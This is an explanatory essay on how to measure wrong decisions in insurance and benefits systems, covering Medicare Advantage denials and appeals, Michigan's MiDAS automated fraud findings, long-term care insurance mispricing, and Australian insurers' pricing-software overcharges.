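If patients appeal 10% of denials, raising the overturn rate from 80% to 90% moves the share of all denials that could have been wrong only from 8–98% to 9–99%. If they appeal just 1%, a 90% overturn rate proves only that at least 0.9% of denials were wrong.

National figures leave almost as much uncertainty. In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million prior authorization requests and denied about 3.4 million of them in full or in part. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of these denials. The KFF figures given earlier, an appeal rate of 11.7% and an overturn rate of 81.7%, imply that between 10% and 98% of denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

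Even these ranges hold only if every appeal reaches the right answer. Millam lost her first two appeals before a judge agreed with her, so someone who counted only those two would have recorded the denial as correct. An appeal can also succeed because the patient's doctor sends new records, and the denial may have been reasonable without them.

Winning an appeal may not help a patient for long. A former case manager told STAT that her supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could start another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in 2022. NaviHealth issued a third denial a few days later, and he lost his appeal against it. He went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from meningitis. NaviHealth says it may deny care again because an obstacle to the patient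 going home has gone, or because it disagrees with the outside contractor. A patient with an 80% chance of winning each appeal has a 51% chance of winning three in a row.

An insurer can also lower its overturn rate without making fewer mistakes overall. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases that patients were likely to appeal. One employee described the goal as making the correct decision early. But if the company took more care only with those cases, it would lose fewer appeals, and patients who were unlikely to appeal would still face as many wrong denials as before.

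### Audits that sample denials

Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing denials at random, whether or not anyone appealed. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, which found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules. According to the Senate report, this rate would amount to 84,812 wrong denials over the year. A result of 13% from a simple random sample of 250 cases has a margin of error of about four percentage points, a much narrower range than appeals can give.

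The audit also suggests that patients who appeal have unusually strong cases. If 13% of the 1,000 denials in the example were wrong, patients who appealed would account for 80 of those 130 errors. The other 50 would be among the 900 denials that nobody appealed, or about 6% of them, and those patients would have gone without care that their plan owed them. So an insurer can lose most of its appeals even when most of its denials are right.

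The 13% figure is an average across many insurers and types of care, and it predates the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate. The inspector general found that wrong denials were especially common for care after a hospital stay, so the rate for that care may be higher. Reviewers can also disagree about these cases, because Medicare's criteria include judgments such as whether a patient needs daily skilled care.

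The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, expanded its audits in 2024 to insurers that cover about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. CMS planned to have doctors re-examine denied requests, but the Senate staff doubted that the doctors would review enough of them. The staff wanted CMS to collect denial rates for each type of care and focus its audits on sudden increases. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% between 2019 and 2022, so regulators who saw only that figure would have missed the much larger rise in the table above.

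### Paying contractors from the savings

In June 2025 CMS announced a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) that would extend prior authorization in traditional Medicare, which has rarely used it. Private contractors in six states were to use AI to help screen requests for selected treatments from January 2026. Under the announced rules, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. CMS pays each contractor a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for quality measures.

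A contractor on these terms can earn more by refusing more requests, even if none of its clinicians has a personal target. Its managers would have a financial reason to set one, as naviHealth's did. To find out whether the payments lead to wrong refusals, CMS would need independent doctors to review a random sample of each contractor's decisions, including those that no patient or doctor challenged.

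## Michigan's unemployment insurance system: fraud findings with no reviewer

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software to find people guilty of unemployment insurance fraud, fine them and begin collecting the money, often without anyone reviewing the case. At Cigna and UnitedHealth, by contrast, a doctor signed each denial. Unemployment insurance is a state-run social insurance scheme, not a commercial product, and it pays people while they are out of work. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined more than 60,000 fraud findings, and few other records allow a comparison between findings made by software alone and those made with staff involved.

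### From a mismatch to a penalty

The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. A contractor, FAST Enterprises, built it around decision rules that the agency supplied and called "logic trees". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in a 2020 opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used the mail. The software could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake, but it recorded that a claimant had intentionally deceived the agency if no answer came in time. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

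MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. It then billed the claimant for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment with interest. If the claimant still did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their state and federal tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

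Some of the discrepancies were artificial. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week, so the agency spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives

$6,000 / 13 ≈ $462 a week

The claimant truthfully reported earning nothing in those seven weeks, but now appears to have hidden about $3,230. The agency's notice to another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, listed her wages as $733.45 for each of 13 weeks.

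A fault in importing records into MiDAS, a $47 million system, also meant that it often accused people of fraud based on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

### What happened to the staff

The agency's previous system required staff to use their discretion. For the new one, the state asked bidders for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the federal district court's second opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (E.D. Mich. 2021). The agency's reports on its later reviews do not give the number of examiners before or after the change, so they cannot be used to calculate decisions per reviewer.

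CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that helped write the tender, had instead recommended that MiDAS suggest a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalties too harsh.

Staff still opened some cases and decided others, but they applied the same logic trees as the software. Their part in a case could also be very small. Hyon Pak answered three paper questionnaires in 2012. Two years later, an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases. The software closed them about four hours later with findings against him, which the agency eventually reversed.

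Even the agency's witnesses could misjudge whether a person or a computer had made a decision. One testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the file had the word "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside each change of status. The changes took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### Treating silence as a confession

A missing answer is weak evidence of guilt if honest people also fail to answer. Suppose 20% of those who receive a questionnaire committed fraud. If 60% of them do not reply, and neither do 50% of the honest people, the share of non-repliers who committed fraud is

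(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%

Silence has raised the probability of fraud only from 20% to 23%, but MiDAS would have penalised all of these people.

Honest claimants in Michigan had many reasons not to reply. The agency often sent its questions long after the benefits had ended. Cahoo received her last benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer claiming. Other people had moved. The questionnaire omitted the basis for the accusation, and the agency had removed a warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. CSG had advised making that warning clearer.

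Some of the people who did not respond had been overpaid. Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. She never saw the questionnaire, so her failure to answer it could not show whether that was true.

### How many findings were wrong

The agency reviewed the findings in stages and published new totals as it went.

| Review | Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
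|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| January to May 2017 | software, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final totals, August 2017 | software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final totals, August 2017 | software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports and court papers usually give the 93% figure, which is accurate for the first batch. In that batch, the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The figure became widely known through Sander Levin, a member of Congress who had requested the review (Associated Press, 2017). A federal appeals court later attributed the figure to the state auditor and relied on it when it let Cahoo's lawsuit proceed. Her lawyers then conceded that they had never obtained such an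 audit and had taken the number from news articles.

The final totals are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the 40,195 automated findings include the whole first batch, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest, and it did not explain why this rate differed from the first batch's. It also changed how it counted cases, putting about 28,000 in the staff-assisted group in May but only 22,589 in August, so the boundary between the two groups is uncertain.

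A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. In other cases the evidence was too weak. When a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. The reversal rates therefore measure how often the agency could not support its accusation of fraud.

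The review also covered decisions that nobody appealed, which are rarely examined. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported a state audit in which judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. By the formula used earlier for Medicare Advantage, those two figures would put the share of wrong findings anywhere between 7% and 99%. When the agency reviewed the 62,784 findings without an appeal, it reversed about 70%, so most of the people who had accepted the accusation, or had never heard of it, had good grounds to contest it.

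### Comparing findings with and without staff

The agency reversed 85% of the findings the software made alone and 44% of those that involved an investigator. It did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the difference may reflect the cases rather than the investigators.

Differences in the cases alone could produce error rates of 85% for the software and 44% for the investigators, even if no investigator had ever changed a result. Suppose 90% of fraud findings would be wrong in weak cases and 40% in strong ones. These error rates would follow if 90% of the software's cases were weak but only 8% of the investigators' cases were. Something like this is plausible because, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the staff-assisted cases had involved contact with the claimant, while many automated findings were based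 on the claimant's failure to respond.

The comparison could also understate what staff achieved, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty and so left out everyone the staff had cleared. Of every 100 people sent to an investigator, 85 might have been innocent, the same proportion as in the automated group. If investigators penalised all 15 guilty people, they would then have had to clear 73 of the innocent ones to bring the error rate down to 44%. The published totals fit that account as well as the one in which staff made no difference.

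The agency reversed about 9,900 findings that an investigator had handled. Its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in the staff-assisted group. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on averaged wages. Averaging was agency policy, so an investigator who followed instructions would repeat the error.

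Another 15% changed when the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and 7.5% when it considered information that had arrived after the original decision. An investigator with time to phone people or wait for mail might have avoided many of these reversals. In 5% of the reversals there had been no overpayment, which an investigator could perhaps have found by checking the benefit calculation.

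Michelle Davison's case shows how little employees' involvement could help. Their names appear beside all but one of the relevant entries in her file. The post office returned a notice as undeliverable. She later gave the agency a new address by telephone, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. The agency issued another fraud finding in January 2015, and she did not win her appeal until May 2017.

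### Why the errors continued for 22 months

Appeals should have exposed the problem, but many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal. MiDAS sent two different notices with the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency believed the claimant had acted intentionally. The notices also did not mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

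The queue of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). When claimants called the collections department to dispute a finding, it told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy was not to transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

Wrong fraud findings also brought in money, so no financial loss would have alerted managers to the errors. MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Some of that growth probably came before MiDAS, and the figures do not show that anyone kept the system running for the revenue. Many of the accused never paid. By May 2017 the agency owed refunds in only 13% of the staff-assisted cases it had reversed, though refunds for all the reviews eventually exceeded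 $20.8 million.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". He and a colleague looked into a complaint that the agency treated every overpayment as fraud, but the colleague testified that they did not find this to be true. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she had known of no problem beyond "a hiccup here or there".

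There is no sign that the agency regularly checked a random sample of findings, as life insurers do. With an error rate of 85%, even 20 files would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, since the chance that half or fewer of them would be wrong is about 1 in 4,000.

The agency's own staff alerted Moffett-Massey that MiDAS was treating matters such as late filing as fraud, and she switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The next month, the US Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to decide fraud cases. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the rules, and in November the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants from outside the agency, with exposing the false accusations. A new governor put him in charge of the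 agency in 2019.

### What the lawsuits decided

A federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, led to the wider review. The state agreed in a settlement to suspend collection on the automated findings and re-examine them (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, agency announcement, 2017).

Grant Bauserman brought the main claim for compensation. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before considering the information he sent. It declared its findings void that September, three weeks after he sued, and later returned the money. The agency argued that he could not also claim damages, because unemployment law already gave him other remedies.

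The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts could sometimes award damages, and concluded that this case did not meet it. The court assumed that Bauserman's allegations were true and did not decide whether the agency had violated his rights. No trial settled that question because the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment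 false fraud suit* (2023).

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs had less success against individual officials. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. According to the opinion, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices and offered them an appeal months or years before it took any money. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and the judges did not decide whether it was. Claims against the two contractors were still pending.

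Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identifies, and trained staff have decided every case since August 2015. That protection depends on having enough staff. After claims surged in the pandemic, the agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. It had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them, so any honest claimants in that group were still waiting for their money.

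## Long-term care insurance: an error that every reviewer shared

Many of Michigan's automated fraud findings had no reviewer, but US long-term care insurers set their prices far too low despite several layers of reviewers. Long-term care policies pay for help with daily life in old age, whether at home, in assisted living or in a nursing home. *Long-Term Care Insurance* (Eaton, 2016), a study for the Society of Actuaries, put the expected nursing home claim at 25 months and $7,700 a month, or about $190,000 in total.

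### Why the price depends on people who leave

Customers may buy a policy in their fifties and not need it until their eighties. Most insurers charge a level premium, which they intend to keep the same for life. In the early years the premium is higher than the cost of the cover, and the insurer invests the excess to pay claims later. The insurer cannot cancel the policy while the customer keeps paying. It can raise the premium, but only for everyone in the state with the same type of policy, and generally only if the state regulator agrees.

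The lapse rate is the share of customers each year who stop paying before they claim. These customers often get nothing back, so the money they paid towards their own later claims helps pay for everyone else's. An insurer that expects many lapses can therefore charge less.

Ignoring deaths, the number of customers left out of 1,000 after 20 years is

at a 5% lapse rate: 1,000 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 358

at a 1% lapse rate: 1,000 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 818

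At the lower lapse rate, more than twice as many people may claim. The price does not have to double, because people who stay also keep paying. Suppose 1,000 customers pay once a year for up to 20 years, those who remain after that cost the insurer an average of $50,000 each, and the insurer earns no interest. It would break even with an annual premium of about $1,400 if 5% of customers leave each year and $2,250 if 1% do, 61% more. If it charges $1,400 and only 1% leave each year, it will collect about $25 million and owe $41 million.

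### What insurers assumed

The General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Care Insurance* (1993) gives some of the earliest figures. The office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied five insurers that had sold more than half of all individual policies. They had told state regulators to expect between 11% and 25% of customers to leave in the first year, and between 4% and 15% a year in the long run. On those assumptions, only 30 to 315 of every 1,000 customers would remain after 20 years. (The two insurers with the highest lapse rates had included deaths.)

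Eaton collected later assumptions from six insurers that had sold the product for at least 15 years. The table shows the averages. The calculation of customers left ignores deaths and applies the long-run lapse rate from the second year. Lapse rates usually fall more gradually, so the true numbers would be somewhat lower.

| Year of pricing | First-year lapse rate | Long-run lapse rate | Customers left after 20 years, per 1,000 | Investment return | Claim costs (2000 = 100) | Premium (2000 = 100) |
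|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 533 | 6.4% | 100 | 100 |
| 2007 | 4.5% | 1.1% | 774 | 5.9% | 117 | 125 |
| 2014 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 831 | 4.6% | 154 | 215 |

Insurers cut their lapse assumptions because customers were keeping their policies. According to ThinkAdvisor's *LTC Claims Doubled From 2001 To 2005, SOA Finds* (2008), a Society of Actuaries study put the lapse rate at 5.5% for 1985 to 2005, down from 7.4% in a similar report published in 2002. Such averages include new customers, who usually leave more often, so they are not directly comparable with the long-run rates in the table. By 2008 insurers generally admitted that they had overestimated lapses and charged too little as a result. LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries' *U.S. Long-Term Care Insurance Persistency* (2010) found that customers became still more likely to keep their policies between 2005 and 2007. (LIMRA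 is an insurance industry research group.)

Other assumptions were wrong in the same direction. Interest rates fell, which matters because insurers hold premiums for decades. Over 30 years, $1,000 grows to about $6,430 at 6.4% but only $3,850 at 4.6%. Customers also lived longer, and by 2014 insurers were assuming death rates 28% lower than in 2000. More people claimed than insurers had expected, and they claimed for longer. For customers aged 90, the 2014 estimate of claim costs was 45% above the 2000 estimate.

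These errors multiplied each other. Compared with the 2000 assumptions, those of 2014 imply 56% more customers after 20 years and 54% higher claim costs per customer. Total claims are therefore about 2.4 times as high, before accounting for longer lives or lower interest rates.

### Who checked the prices

An insurer's own actuaries, or consultants it hired, chose the assumptions. State regulators reviewed a memorandum explaining them, which many states required before approving a policy. Once the insurer sold the policies, an appointed actuary gave a formal opinion each year on whether its reserves were adequate, and auditors examined its accounts. Many insurers also passed some of the risk to reinsurers, which would lose their own money if the prices were too low.

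Regulators' checks on lapse assumptions were weak. Officials in Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin told the General Accounting Office that they rarely asked for actual data to test them. One official said the state could demand such data only when an insurer first filed a policy or asked for a price increase. By May 1993, 13 states had adopted a model rule that required insurers to report their actual lapse rates.

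More demanding regulators would still have had little data to examine. Only two of the five insurers could supply more than two years of lapse data. The insurers told the General Accounting Office that they had based their first assumptions on other insurance for the elderly, mainly Medigap policies, which cover costs that Medicare does not. Eaton says that early long-term care prices used lapse rates similar to those for annuities, which pay a regular income.

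Insurers also relied on common sources for other assumptions. In 2000, many were still estimating claims from a national nursing home survey from 1985. Assisted living and home care spread over the following two decades, and people who would have put off entering a nursing home claimed for these services instead. In *Consedine v. Penn Treaty Network America Insurance*, Judge Leavitt (2012) found that no long-term care insurer had anticipated how far claims would rise as a result.

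A reviewer who compared one insurer's assumptions with the rest of the market would have found them normal. If five reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching an error and work from separate evidence, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If they all use the same evidence and reason from it in the same way, the chance is 50%, and adding a sixth reviewer would not reduce it. Eaton makes a similar point about insurers, comparing a 40% chance of a price increase to a 40% chance of rain, which falls on every house in the neighbourhood.

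Many of the people who did look at lapses worried about the opposite problem. A congressman had asked the General Accounting Office how many customers were losing their cover and the money they had paid for it. The office subtitled its report "High Percentage of Policyholders Drop Policies". In June 1993 the NAIC approved a policy of requiring insurers to give something back to customers who left.

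### Waiting decades for the claims

Back-testing should eventually expose a wrong assumption, but here the evidence came very late. In 2014, Eaton's six insurers had 70 times as much data on customers at the ages when most claims occur as they had in 2000. Eaton estimated that the uncertainty in projected claim costs, measured as a standard deviation, fell from 31% in 2000 to 9% in 2014.

The industrial company General Electric (GE) sold part of its large insurance business between 2004 and 2006 and kept the rest. It reinsured about 300,000 long-term care policies that other companies had sold. Each year it tested whether its reserves and future premiums would cover future claims. General Electric (2018) told investors that it had passed this test every year before 2017, and that accounting rules therefore required it to keep its original assumptions.

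These repeated passes were weaker evidence than they seemed. GE had been making small adjustments to its existing projections as claims came in. In 2017, with help from two outside actuarial firms and an audit review by KPMG, it rebuilt the projections from the newer data on older customers and found a very large shortfall. In one of its younger groups of policies, about 40% of all claims ever made by people aged 80 or over had arrived in the previous two years.

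The long delay also makes an error more expensive to correct. In the simplified example above, the insurer should have charged 61% more from the start. If it discovers this after 10 years, it has to raise the premium by 128% for the remaining 10. After 15 years, it would need an increase of 262%, even if no policyholders cancelled because of it.

Slow feedback only partly explains what happened at GE. According to *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020), from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the company lowered its projections of future claim costs between 2015 and 2017, while the cost of claims was rising. The SEC found that GE had not told investors about the resulting uncertainty. GE neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the penalty also covered its power business.

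### What the error cost insurers

GE took a pre-tax charge of $9.5 billion for the last quarter of 2017 and expected to put about $15 billion into its insurance subsidiaries over seven years (General Electric, *GE Provides Update on Insurance Review; $6.2B After-Tax GAAP Charge in 4Q'17*, 2018). The second figure is higher mainly because insurance regulators require more cautious assumptions than the best estimate used in ordinary accounts. Both figures include GE's other remaining insurance, but long-term care was the main cause. Other insurers had losses too, and Fox Business' *The Bad Bet That Insurers Can't Shake* put the industry's pre-tax charges in recent years at $10.5 billion.

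Unlike GE, Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania insurer that sold little except long-term care cover, could not afford to pay. By 2001 it knew that its claims were higher than expected and its reserves too small. It increased the reserves five times between 2001 and 2008, by about $290 million in total, and asked state regulators to approve higher premiums.

| Year of request | Average increase requested | Share of requested increases approved |
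|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 92% |
| 2003 | 16% | 80% |
| 2005 | 23% | 66% |
| 2006 | 37% | 54% |

The company had found the error but needed the regulators' permission to correct it. Its reinsurer then cited the regulators' refusals as grounds for withholding security for the claims it owed, and the two companies ended the arrangement. In January 2009, with the company's agreement, a court put Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner in charge of it. In October the commissioner asked the court to liquidate the company.

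At the trial, Milliman, the actuarial firm that had advised Penn Treaty since 2002 and now worked for the commissioner, estimated that the main company was $2.1 billion short at the end of 2009. The owners' expert put the gap at $833 million. Milliman had raised its projection of future claims by more than $1 billion in six months without new claims data, and Leavitt rejected its estimate. She refused to order liquidation, partly because the commissioner had turned down justified price increases in Pennsylvania and discouraged other states from granting them. The NAIC (2013) supported the commissioner on appeal, arguing that he had good reason to think the necessary increases were unachievable.

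The court ordered liquidation in March 2017, when the main company's reserves exceeded its assets by about $3.5 billion. That gap does not prove that Milliman's 2009 estimate was right, because the commissioner had stopped filing for new price increases in 2009, which both sides agreed had cost the companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurance Business' *What's behind the Penn Treaty liquidation* reported that by 2017 Penn Treaty and its subsidiary would have needed a 300% premium increase to balance their books.

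According to *In Re* (Leavitt, 2021), a later opinion on the liquidation, the two companies together had 72,936 policies, $4.4 billion in reserves for future obligations and $469 million in assets. State guaranty associations, which collect money from other insurers when one fails, took over the policies. By the end of 2018 they had charged those insurers about $2 billion. Health insurers owed most of this, and some of them may never have sold long-term care cover. Some states let insurers recover part of the money through lower taxes.

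Estimates of the final cost depend heavily on interest. In *Estimate of Guaranty Association Covered Liabilities*, Bodnar (2017) calculated that the associations would have to pay $4.3 billion beyond the companies' assets. At an assumed return of 4.25% a year, they would need only $2.7 billion at the outset.

### What it cost customers

The guaranty associations cap benefits at $300,000 per person in most states. About 43,200 Penn Treaty customers had policies worth more than their state's limit, and 300 had reached that limit by March 2021. The associations also raised premiums by an average of 42%, and by 410% in one case.

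Customers of solvent insurers faced large premium increases too. Eaton reports rises of 25% to 100% in a single year for people who had bought the policies to make their old age more predictable. Premiums can also depend on the state. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2021) noted that customers of SHIP, another failed insurer, were paying substantially different premiums for the same cover because their regulators had made different decisions.

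The increases have continued into 2026. In June, ABC7 New York's *Senior New Yorker fighting back against insurance industry amid steep premium hikes* (2026) described an 83-year-old man whose premium was rising almost 100% over four years. IANS's *US retirees face rising care insurance bills* (2026), published in late November, summarised a Wall Street Journal report on Lon and Mary Jo Cooke, a Michigan couple who had to choose between a 92% increase and reduced benefits. The increase would take their combined premium to $10,826 a year in 2029, which implies they had been paying about $5,640. Their insurer, Brighthouse Financial, said it offered customers ways to adjust their cover.

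### Whether insurers could have known

Insurers defend their prices as reasonable at the time they set them. Leavitt accepted this for Penn Treaty's older policies, finding that the company had used the information available and that its assumptions were generally consistent with the industry's. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Birth of LTCi*, an industry spokesman named Slome says the original assumptions had "a quite reasonable foundation".

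Data from the early 1990s partly support this defence. A trade association found that about 8.5% of customers at 26 insurers ended their policies in 1992, even after it excluded the first 18 months of a policy, when people leave most often. An actuary who assumed a long-run lapse rate of 5% would have looked cautious, and nobody could check that assumption against customers who had held these policies for 20 years.

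But there were also signs that the lapse rate would fall. In 1993 the General Accounting Office reported that 14.6% of customers had left in the first year, while insurers had projected 19.4%. Insurers also believed that people were starting to keep their policies longer. The office warned that if lapses stayed below the estimates, insurers might later raise premiums and price some customers out.

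In a preliminary survey of about 800 people who had ended their policies, 44% had replaced them with another long-term care policy, which was another clue that lapse rates might fall. These customers still wanted cover and had switched to a different version of a new and changing product. One would expect less switching, and so a lower lapse rate, once products settled down or customers became too old or ill to qualify for a new policy.

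So by 1993 insurers and regulators could have known the likely direction of the error, though not its size. Any reviewer could still have run a sensitivity test, an ordinary step in validating a model, by recalculating the premium with a 1% lapse rate and asking what the insurer would do if lapses were that low. Eaton later estimated that, on the data available in 2000, there was a 40% chance that insurers across the industry would need to raise prices, by an average of 34%. That estimate depends on judgments made years afterwards and leaves out interest rates. Even so, a risk of that size was hard to reconcile with selling the policies as level-premium products.

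Competition gave insurers a reason not to act on the risk. More than 130 companies had sold these policies by 1990, and in 2000 the highest premiums were still twice the lowest. An insurer that priced for very few lapses would have lost customers to more optimistic rivals, and the most optimistic would have attracted the most. Low prices may also have made the lapse assumption less accurate by encouraging customers to keep their policies. Leavitt thought Penn Treaty's customers probably kept theirs because they could not buy similar cover elsewhere at the same price.

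Penn Treaty's own choices weaken its defence further. One of its most damaging products, sold between 1996 and 2001, offered inflation protection or unlimited lifetime benefits and had unusually lenient conditions for claiming. By then most of the industry was moving to policies with stricter claim conditions, and the official warning about lapses was at least three years old.

Insurers are unlikely to repeat the same mistake, because a lapse assumption of 0.7% has little room to fall. Eaton estimated a 10% chance that policies priced in 2014 would need a premium increase, though the study was intended to reassure people who sell the product. But reviewers still rely on the same evidence. The American Academy of Actuaries and the Society of Actuaries' *Long-Term Care Insurance Mortality and Lapse Study* based its recommended lapse rates for minimum reserves on one pooled study of the years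 2000 to 2011. A later study by LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries, with data from 18 companies, ends in 2016. When the Society of Actuaries asked insurers about joining a new study, participation was "not what we hoped for", an official told regulators (Rupe, *Long-term care feasibility study participation 'not what we hoped for'*).

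## Australian insurers' missing discounts: a sound rule applied wrongly

Software at Australian home and car insurers often produced a higher price than the insurer had promised. This could happen even when the model estimated the cost of a policy correctly and managers set a reasonable discount. Long-term care insurers, in contrast, built their prices on a wrong assumption.

In October 2021 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, told insurers to look for such failures. It then wrote to 11 insurers that together held 68% of the market. ASIC's *When the price is not right* (2023) reports that these insurers had overcharged more than 5.6 million customers and expected to repay over A$815 million. The total covers failures reported since January 2018 and includes interest and taxes.

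| Insurer | Estimated repayments | Policies | Average per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Australia Group (IAG) | A$447.2 million | 4,254,000 | A$105 |
| RACQ | A$222.0 million | 759,000 | A$292 |
| QBE | A$90.4 million | 746,000 | A$121 |
| All others | A$56.0 million | 779,000 | A$72 |

Between October 2021 and April 2023, the insurers reported more than 600 suspected pricing failures. The median failure had lasted 52 days when the insurer identified it, but 35 had lasted more than five years. Some failures that insurers reported before the review had lasted more than ten years. These figures exclude 181 reports without usable dates. Many of those may involve old failures, because a firm with poor records would struggle to say when one began.

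### How a renewal loses its discount

Price floors account for more than A$379 million of the repayments. Some insurers set a fixed minimum premium, while others limited how far a customer's price could fall from one year to the next, a practice the industry calls cupping.

In this invented example, an insurer prices a renewal using the method of Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), an IAG company. The customer paid A$1,000 last year and has earned a 20% loyalty discount, but the insurer does not let a price fall by more than 10% in a year.

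1. The pricing model produces a base premium of A$950.
2. The software takes off 20%, which leaves A$760.
3. That is 24% less than last year, so the cup raises the price to A$900.
4. The software works backwards to a base premium that makes the discount come out right: A$900 / 0.8 = A$1,125.
5. The renewal notice shows a base premium of A$1,125, a 20% discount of A$225 and a price of A$900.

The customer has received only A$50 off a premium of A$950, or about 5%, and has paid A$140 too much. Yet each component would pass its own test, because the model's estimate may be accurate, the discount code takes off exactly 20%, and the cup limits the fall to 10%. The fault would appear only in an end-to-end test, which compares the final price with what the insurer told the customer.

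ASIC's remedy is to apply the floor before the discount. The base premium of A$950 is above the A$900 floor, so the floor has no effect and the customer pays A$760. But the price has then fallen by more than the insurer wanted to allow. With a base premium B, a discount d and a floor F, the insurer can respect both the discount and the floor only if

B × (1 − d) ≥ F

In the example, A$760 is less than A$900, so no programmer could satisfy both rules. Someone has to decide whether the discount or the floor takes priority. An insurer could keep the floor and tell customers about it, but ASIC considers a phrase such as "minimum premiums may apply" inadequate when it is buried in a long document.

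### The A$40 million penalty

IAL used its cup on policies sold under the NRMA Insurance brand from March 2014 to September 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023), this raised the price of about 705,000 policies some 1,785,000 times. Customers lost A$60.2 million in discounts before taxes, an average of about A$34 each time. Some paid too much even in years when the cup did not apply, because the software used the previous year's inflated base premium to calculate the next one.

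IAL had designed the cup deliberately, because it was introducing larger discounts and worried about losing revenue. The same project was also meant to make discounts more transparent. Staff knew that the cup would reduce discounts. Some raised concerns, and some realised that customers would not notice because the numbers on the notice would still add up. IAL had several opportunities to remove the cup between 2014 and 2016. None of the committees that first approved it directly addressed whether customers could see its effect, and nobody told the board.

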